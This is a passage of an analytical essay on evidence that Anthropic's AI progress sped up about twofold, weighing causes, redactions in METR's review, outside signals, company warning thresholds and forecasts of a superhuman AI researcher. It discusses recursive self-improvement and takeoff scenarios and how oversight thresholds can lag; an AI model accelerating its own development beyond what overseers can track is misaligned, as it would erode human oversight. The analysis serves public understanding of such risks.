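A rough calculation supports this reading. At 1.9 times the old pace, the year to October 2026 contained about 23 months of old-pace progress. If Mythos brought eight months of that progress in two calendar months, the other ten calendar months brought 15, which is 1.5 times the old pace. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos brought six months of progress in two, which leaves 1.7 times the old pace for the rest of the year. However, this method understates the acceleration, because removing the fastest two months would lower the average pace of any uneven record.

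The two readings lead to different forecasts. If the pace stayed at 1.9, the following year would bring another 23 months of progress at the old pace, while a pace of 1.63 without another jump would bring about 20. The readings also suggest different causes, since a jump is more likely to come from a new idea or a larger model, and a faster trend from something that helps with every model, such as better research tools.

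### What caused it

METR, which had Anthropic's compute records, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Public figures also make this explanation look unlikely. The old trend already includes ordinary growth in compute, so only extra growth could have raised the pace. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, doubling the pace through training compute alone would require a company to increase that compute about 117-fold in a year, instead of the usual 4.5-fold. Even a 1.3-fold acceleration would require a twelvefold increase.

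Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speed-up, since one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. But to double overall progress through hiring alone, Anthropic would have needed nearly 13 times as many researchers within a year. By Greenblatt's rule for combining labour with compute, doubling progress takes 5.3 times as much labour as the old trend would have supplied, and that trend already included staff growth of about 2.4-fold a year at leading laboratories.

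An acceleration of 1.3 would still have required almost fivefold growth in staff. But headcount may understate what hiring contributes, because a few people who bring valuable ideas from elsewhere could matter more than hundreds of others.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80% of it. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says Anthropic redacted the reasons for the attribution.

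The table compares Anthropic's old pace of progress with the pace AI alone would have produced if it had caused half, 80% or all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | AI caused half | AI caused 80% | AI caused all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.32 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 3 times |

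The estimate of AI's contribution depends more on how much the pace has increased than on how much of the increase AI caused. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution is a factor of between 1.5 and 2, as long as AI caused at least half of the increase. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6 across the range of speedups that METR found unsurprising.

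Some interviewees explained how AI could have had such an effect. One researcher said that setting up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI, staff were testing far more ideas. This is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because it describes research that would not otherwise have happened. But the extra experiments still need chips, and many may produce nothing useful.

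#### Why AI probably did not start it

METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and staff surveys support this. About seven months before their fourfold estimate in spring 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them only 1.25 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would have made overall progress about 9% faster. AI could not have doubled the pace of progress in October 2025 unless its users were badly underestimating its effect, and METR's 2025 trial suggests that people tend to overestimate it.

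Anthropic also credited people with the research behind the Mythos jump. If both judgements are right, human ideas started the acceleration and AI then took over as its main cause. Either the human contribution faded while AI's grew, or both continued and the pace kept rising through 2026. A straight line fitted to a few models can't show which happened. The second would be more worrying, because Anthropic would have ended the year moving faster than its average for the year.

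#### How much AI would have to help

Cotra tests the attribution another way, by working out how much more productive AI would have to make researchers. The reasoning is close to Greenblatt's but gives labour and compute for experiments equal weight, so AI has to multiply researchers' output by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, so the initial uplift would have to be between four and nine times.

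Cotra points out that Greenblatt's simple rule leaves out how faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the same rate as before. AI therefore has to help more and more just to hold the new pace, and after several months the necessary uplift might be around tenfold. Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day in the outside world, with everything from reading to conversation sped up.

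In October, Anthropic's staff used emoji to answer informal Slack polls about how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. Their average estimate was about 12-fold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra is surprised by how closely the average matches the estimate of ten.

The match adds little support. Cotra obtained the figure of ten by assuming that METR was right about the pace and the cause, so the figure can't confirm either. The poll has all the weaknesses of earlier surveys, and employees who are 12 times as fast at the tasks they give to AI may be far less than 12 times as productive overall. If the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.4, and better algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, the same calculation gives an initial uplift of about 2.6. That is close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated in July from the amount of code.

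An uplift of ten would mean either that AI's usefulness rose very steeply between July and October, or that Kwa and Greenblatt's estimates were much too low. Both are possible, since the summer's figures were based on different models from the internal ones in October. But anyone who finds an uplift of ten implausible has a reason to believe that the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate, or that AI caused less of it.

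### Whether the acceleration could continue

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a summary, Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell how close any single constraint, such as code review or experiment compute, came to being a bottleneck.

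The finding is weaker than it may sound. A constraint can slow research without preventing it from speeding up, as human code review evidently does at Anthropic. Some bottlenecks also appear only after other steps become faster. A three-month training run hardly limits a team that needs three months to prepare the next one, but it becomes the main constraint once AI has cut the preparation to a week.

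Cotra's argument about easy ideas also applies here. If AI must keep becoming more useful just to maintain a doubled pace, the acceleration could stall without any identifiable obstacle. This would happen if the models improved too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research.

So far, METR's evidence mostly concerns AI as an aid to human researchers, although some employees said that AI was beginning to work more independently on parts of the training process. Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that a simple extrapolation leads to dramatic results within about a year, and both call it naive. The extrapolation assumes that the gains compound, which one year of faster progress at one company can't show.

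### What Anthropic removed

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR, the terms allowed it to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some items were hard to list because an informative description would have revealed the confidential information.

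Readers can inspect the index and argue about it, as dprkay did, but, unusually for a scientific report, they can't see most of what METR found more informative. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, replied publicly to the report. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much." He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it.

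Anthropic's argument has some force in this case. If a particular use of AI really has doubled the pace of progress, publishing it might help other companies do the same, and the public would then face several accelerating companies instead of one. But a detailed account of how AI speeds up research is both the best evidence of a takeoff and the most useful thing for a competitor to read, so evidence becomes harder to publish as it becomes more convincing.

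Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without publishing it. He also thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, so it probably isn't conclusive.

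dprkay makes the narrower criticism that the trend lines on METR's chart might lead readers to see a sharper change than they would in the points alone. dprkay does not accuse METR of bad faith, and notes that METR was free to share almost none of the relevant data.

One reason to trust METR's judgement is that it does not seem to have expected this result. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The evidence apparently changed their minds, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for the result.

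### Who could have known, and when

METR's analysis dates the change of pace to October 2025. The public learned of the finding about thirteen months later, on 5 November 2026. The table shows the evidence each group had in between.

| Date | Anthropic and its staff | METR | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Early use of new models, with no later scores for comparison | Released models | Released models |
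| November 2025 | Staff survey with a median twofold gain | The published survey result | The published survey result |
| March 2026 | Daily use of Mythos Preview | Its own tests of an early version of Mythos | Older models |
| April 2026 | Scores showing a jump at Mythos | The same scores, once published | The jump and a fourfold gain reported by staff |
| May 2026 | Internal monitoring for signs of acceleration | Some of Anthropic's non-public evidence | METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report |
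| August 2026 | A speed-up from AI of just under two, possibly more | The private risk report and the start of its access | A statement that the speed-up was below two |
| October 2026 | Scores for newer unreleased models and the Slack polls | Eleven weeks of internal data | Released models and company statements |
| 5 November 2026 | The full evidence | Most of the evidence it had asked for | METR's conclusions without most of the evidence |

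Nobody could have recognised the change in October 2025, because a new trend stands out from ordinary scatter only after several models follow it, and none of those models existed yet.

The first public hint came within weeks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that staff who used the model heavily estimated a median twofold gain and a mean gain above threefold. On LessWrong, *wunan's Shortform* quoted an outside researcher who suspected that these numbers were inflated, but who also thought that Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out an imminent acceleration. The doubt about the numbers was reasonable, because fewer than twenty people had answered and METR's trial had shown how wrong such answers could be.

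In the spring, Anthropic wrote that it took the fourfold gain reported for Mythos seriously and that the figure matched its experience of the model. Redwood Research asked whether this was really the company's view, since the claim seemed so unlikely if taken literally. Epoch AI's comparison of curves, published on 16 April, found only the acceleration that reasoning models had brought in 2024.

In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly for relying on a weak staff survey. It asked the company to report evidence that would appear before the effects showed up in finished models. METR says in its updated review that by then it had seen some of the non-public evidence through other work with the company. In June, Anthropic published its eightfold figure for code and described it as a sign of acceleration.

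So five months before METR's report, the company had told the public that something was speeding up, but it had not said how much faster its models were improving or how much of the speedup came from AI.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was still speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. METR, which was already reading the private version of the report, used its figures to work out that the pace had risen 1.97-fold by one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two." In its later review of the report, METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

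By late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who read every system card and risk report could therefore have reached an estimate close to METR's before METR published. But they would have had to trust Anthropic's numbers, and would have had no independent view of the cause.

Most people did not read system cards and heard about the acceleration on the day of METR's report, when AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The one-sentence summary left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

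Only part of the thirteen months was unavoidable. A doubling takes roughly five months to stand out from ordinary scatter, so an analyst with Anthropic's internal scores might have had a clear signal by March 2026, when staff were already using Mythos. With a four-month release delay, an outsider would have waited until about July. The remaining months were spent interpreting the evidence, arranging METR's access, and carrying out and publishing the assessment.

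If the pace doubled in October 2025, Anthropic made as much progress in those thirteen months as it would have made in 26 at the old pace. If the pace rose by a factor of only 1.3, an analyst with the same internal scores would need about 17 months to see a clear signal, and would still be waiting in early 2027.

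## Signs outside the laboratories

People with no access to an AI company can still look for signs of a takeoff in the discoveries its models make, the companies' revenue, the price of chips, and national economic statistics. Some of these signs come much later than others. A company can announce a discovery before it releases the model that made it, but revenue rises only after customers start paying, and economic statistics change only after many employers have learned to use the model well.

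### Security flaws

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) is the broadest count of discoveries. They plotted all the public data they could find on discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

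Cybersecurity sped up the most. The table includes cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The yearly rates are projections based on each project keeping its pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
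| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI is credited with finding only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws, so either most finders didn't mention using it or much of the rise has another cause. METR suggests that people may be spending more to find flaws, some of them because they fear an attack. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. Exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years, so the gap may still close.

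### Mathematics and algorithms

Mathematicians are writing more papers. In combinatorics, submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper, and no fall in errors in theorems since 2022.

Counts of solved problems from famous lists are harder to inflate. By METR's count, AI helped resolve three items from five such lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture and half of a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green. Problems from the much longer list left by Paul Erdős also seem to be getting solved faster, but the solution dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons nobody has explained. METR concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated, but called the evidence from the famous lists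 weak.

The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes hundreds of important results from OpenAI, and the solution in 88 hours of a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. People had solved only one of the seven problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. At a rate of one every 26 years, the chance of two solutions in a given two-month period would be about 1 in 50,000.

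As of August, METR had found no clear acceleration in any of the seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms that it followed, including a chess engine, file compression and commercial optimisation software. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with a single change, which made the engine 0.6% faster.

Two of the seven involve small-scale AI research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI had made five credited contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement in the contest's history. METR found this lack of acceleration puzzling, since AI had done well on individual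 optimisation problems.

One explanation is that companies keep their better training methods secret. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps outsiders develop frontier language models. The public contests may therefore be weak evidence about research inside the companies.

On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, an efficient method whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. It is a theoretical advance, and may or may not make practical software faster. METR's series for the optimisation program Gurobi gets a new figure only once a year, so even a practical gain could take many months to appear there.

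A burst of discoveries can happen without any change in the pace of AI progress. Suppose a field has 500 open problems of similar difficulty, all slightly too hard for today's best model. If models improve by the same amount every month, they will solve almost none for a while, then hundreds within a few months, until none are left. The burst shows that models have become good enough to solve these problems, but not how fast they were improving or whether AI contributed to that improvement.

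Discoveries are still a useful early sign of capability. Patel describes some of the mathematical results as publicity for models that companies had not yet released, and the public sees such results before anyone outside the company can test the model.

### Revenue and the price of chips

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies can train a model to do well on a test, but customers pay only if they find it useful. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annualised rate in early 2026.

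Much of that apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies' revenues together. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with nine times the revenue of another, and that the first company's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and the second's tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

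Todd therefore suggests watching what happens once Anthropic earns most of the total. If it keeps growing tenfold a year, the industry as a whole has accelerated. If its growth falls to OpenAI's rate, it was mostly taking market share. Anthropic's growth did speed up for a while, when its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted this could last, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers.

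Forecasters use the same figures to predict when AI will take over research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extended the trend from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The article calls this exercise slightly silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had a more careful method. The project estimated that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then guessed how much revenue a company would have by the time the company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The method ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of chips that serve customers.

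At 15 points a year, the formula gives tenfold growth, although the group assumes five- to sevenfold because it expects a slowdown. If a takeoff doubled the pace to 30 points a year, the formula would give 100-fold growth. No large company could get enough chips for that, so the shortage would limit revenue just when revenue should be most informative. A company in a takeoff might also move chips from customers to research, which would slow its revenue growth. OpenAI could plausibly do this. According to a post reproduced with *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company ranks automating AI research above making models that sell.

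A takeoff might show up in chip prices instead. Todd argues that as AI workers become more valuable, so do the chips that run them. The cost of renting computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but in the spring of 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. Anyone can follow rental prices from week to week, so a change would appear in them much sooner than in company accounts. But like chip purchases, rental prices would rise just as readily if ordinary demand grew.

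### Productivity and output

Economic statistics would be among the last signs to appear. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Anyone relying on this figure would conclude that nothing unusual was happening, but METR reported in the same month that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

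The economy as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter by the government's revised estimate. The estimate was revised upward partly because of business investment in the AI build-out. Data centres count towards output when companies build them, whether or not their chips later speed anything up, so this growth mostly measures spending by AI companies and their suppliers.

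Productivity statistics would lag an AI takeoff mainly because employers have to adopt the technology and it has to help in enough of the economy to move an average. Publication adds less delay, since the first figures for a quarter come out within weeks. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) puts information technology at 1% of the economy, with well-defined coding tasks a small part of that. If AI doubled the output of an industry of that size over two years with no extra staff, national productivity growth would rise by about half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

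Patel thinks today's models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the work of his video editor. He thinks AI can become very good at AI research while most other jobs look unchanged, and that general improvement comes later. If he is right, we should expect flat productivity figures early in a takeoff.

### Naam's case that nothing has exploded

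Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of visible change. In his September essay, he accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens, the small units of text that models process, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If the extra AI use caused the increase in experiments, each doubling of use added about 7% to their number. Naam also argues that training and thinking time bring diminishing returns, and that Anthropic has needed more powerful AI just to maintain its pace. He thinks large groups of agents help less than people expect because they mostly solve problems sooner instead of solving harder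 ones.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is plausible. If Cunningham and colleagues had used Greenblatt's August estimate of a 1.7-fold gain instead of the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, they would have found the loop about 4.6 times too weak, which is close to the bottom of Naam's range.

According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, another of Naam's main points is that there is no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated. How strongly this counts against an acceleration depends on the acceleration's size. With a four-month release delay, a tripling of the industry's pace takes about seven months to become clear in public scores. Naam published on 27 September, so he had good grounds to rule out a tripling that began before March.

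He couldn't rule out much else. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times since October 2025 for all developers together. By the same calculation, outsiders wouldn't clearly see an increase of that size until March 2027, about 17 months after it began. A sharper speed-up that began over the summer would also have been invisible in September. The public evidence changed within the next six weeks, when METR published its report on Anthropic and Claude Fable 5.2 set its record.

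Sceptics can accept those results without giving up the main argument. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. If the acceleration depends on companies increasing their budgets, it would stop when the budgets stopped growing.

#### The reply from mathematics

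Patel makes the strongest case on the other side. In April 2025 he complained that language models knew almost every recorded fact but had not made a single discovery. Anyone who said then that AI mathematics should be visible but wasn't would have been right about the evidence. Yet eighteen months later AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the lack of early signs was a poor guide to what came next.

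He expects the same to happen in AI research, because a computer can check much of it. For example, a company can measure how well a model trained with a new method predicts text it has never seen. Mathematicians value new theories and good questions, which AI has so far rarely supplied, but an AI company mainly wants methods that work. Patel thinks persistence and wide knowledge are enough to find many of them. He cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a friend at an AI company believes people could have invented two years earlier.

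One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, since a model can score higher on a badly chosen measure without becoming more capable. Patel answers that real advances have tended to improve many measures at once. Reasoning models, for instance, began with school mathematics and simple programming and then proved useful almost everywhere.

METR's data expose a weak point in the comparison. Results in the nanoGPT contest are about as easy to check as any in AI research, and anyone with a good model can enter, yet AI had barely changed the contest's course by August. Experiments also require chips in a way that proofs don't. However, the contest results predate the autumn's models, and mathematics also looked unpromising until shortly before the breakthrough.

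Further mathematical results won't settle this disagreement, since both writers already accept that AI is extremely good at mathematics. If AI began to set most of the nanoGPT speedrun records, and the records fell much faster on the same hardware, that would be strong evidence against Naam's view that diminishing returns cancel most of the gain. An index that kept rising at twice the old rate through several releases from different companies would also be strong evidence, provided that the companies' spending on compute and staff had not sped up as well.

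Patel's forecast is easier to test because it predicts such fast progress. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. On the public index, a sixfold pace would add nearly six extra points a month, enough to detect after about one month of research, or five months with a typical release delay. If a company hands nearly all its research to AI and its models are still gaining 14 points a year after that, his forecast is wrong.

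## Company warning thresholds and the time left after a warning

AI companies have tried to decide in advance how much acceleration should count as a warning. In 2026 Anthropic came close enough to its own threshold to show how well setting one in advance works.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress has gone through a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

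1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. This must also be twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

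A footnote defines doubling as making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose an ordinary year triples both compute and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. The policy therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress.

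OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in 2025. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" level if it helped researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. One level in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was AI substantially accelerating progress from past rates, but the framework gave no number. Another was a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

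A doubled pace would meet the first of Anthropic's two conditions and might count as substantial under Google DeepMind's wording, but would be far below OpenAI's fivefold standard. That standard would also give a very late warning. If OpenAI took three months to confirm a fivefold pace, it would make as much progress in that time as in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

### One threshold through 2026

Anthropic revised its rule as its models got closer to the threshold. On 10 February, under an older version of the rule, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

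Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new threshold would be met if AI compressed two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace, and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance.

Five days later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The reported fourfold gain in its staff's productivity would easily have met the threshold on the other reading. On the reading Anthropic chose, the company was still far from the threshold, because it thought doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40-fold.

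In its May review of the February risk report, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

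The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence against full automation, which would be hard to hide. It is weak evidence that no company has doubled its pace, because outsiders might not notice a doubling for months.

The August risk report covered models up to 15 July, including an internal-only model that Anthropic called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that this model's lead over Claude Mythos 5 was small on one measure but not on the other. It was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

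Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it built Model 2 for a narrower purpose. If so, an index of general ability could underrate the models that matter most for a takeoff, since a company might train its best research model only for research.

In that report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two, although one of its private indicators implied 1.97. By early November, it had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed already, and Cotra argued that the company had crossed it.

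This disagreement arises partly because Anthropic and METR measured different things. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI had sped up research, while METR estimated how fast models were improving from all causes. If the overall pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is less than twofold. The policy, however, requires only a doubled pace and a plausible case that automation was a substantial cause. METR's central estimates meet both conditions, so Cotra's reading fits the policy better than one that requires AI alone to double the pace.

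On Anthropic's index, doubling the old pace would mean gaining about 30 points a year. METR's main analysis implies a gain of about 29, which is close to that.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

An indicator of 1.97 is only 0.03 below the threshold, but METR's estimates from the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions. "Not yet doubled" and "may already have doubled" can therefore describe the same evidence. The policy sets no required level of confidence, so which description the public hears depends on how sure the company thinks it has to be.

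That choice can move a warning by almost a year. Suppose a company's pace is 1.5 times the old rate and rises by 0.1 every month, so it reaches twice the old rate after five months. The company's estimates are right on average, with a standard error of 0.4.

| When the company sounds the alarm | Estimate needed | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unless it is 95% sure the pace is below 2 | 1.34 | None |
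| When its central estimate reaches 2 | 2 | 5 months |
| When it is 95% sure the pace is above 2 | 2.66 | Nearly 12 months |

Between the second alarm and the third, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in about 15 months. The first rule avoids that delay but triggers the alarm when the pace is only 1.5 times the old one.

A false alarm does little harm if the company responds by measuring more carefully and inviting outside reviewers, but it is expensive if the company has to stop training. So it makes sense to take steps like measurement and review early, and to save steps like stopping training for stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it doesn't set any for AI research.

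According to Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's old policy committed it to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The current policy replaces that commitment with more flexible responses. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

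Under Anthropic's current policy, a model that crosses the research threshold counts as "highly capable". If the company's public risk report then leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish comments. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems. It promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

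Mowshowitz doubts that any leading company will follow its thresholds exactly. He expects companies to change or get around a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger even if their rules miss it. That flexibility might produce sensible decisions, but it makes the threshold less useful as a commitment. When a company decides whether its own model has crossed an uncertain threshold, it can delay the consequences by asking for more evidence.

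The threshold also gave METR something specific to compare with the private data and gave Cotra a published standard for challenging the company's position. A vague promise to watch for acceleration would have been much harder to dispute.

### How quickly a doubled pace could compound

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the pace of progress is already twice the old rate, and doubles again after every 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, then one and a half, and so on, so any number of doublings fits within a year. In reality, training time and chip supply would slow this down well before the end.

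The result depends on how much progress each doubling requires, though the difference isn't visible for the first six months. If each doubling takes twice as much progress as the one before, the pace doubles every six months and is eight times the old rate after a year. If each takes three times as much, the second doubling takes nine months, and the pace after a year is still only four times the old rate.

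In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues make a related calculation from historical data, using central estimates of the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But that period begins only when AI does all the research, and in August Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous.

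### The November forecasts

METR's report also led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when companies will have a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

Lifland and colleagues first turned METR's findings into a factor for AI's contribution alone, and they use 1.7. If AI caused 80% of a doubling of the pace, simple addition gives 1.8. But causes of growth usually multiply, in which case AI contributed 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributed 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for a product of 2. Their figure agrees with this second method, which also gives 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old rate and 2.4 if it is three times.

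A factor of 1.7 put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very fast AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%.

The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
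| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software explosion | During 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

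All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their previous forecasts were much later. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

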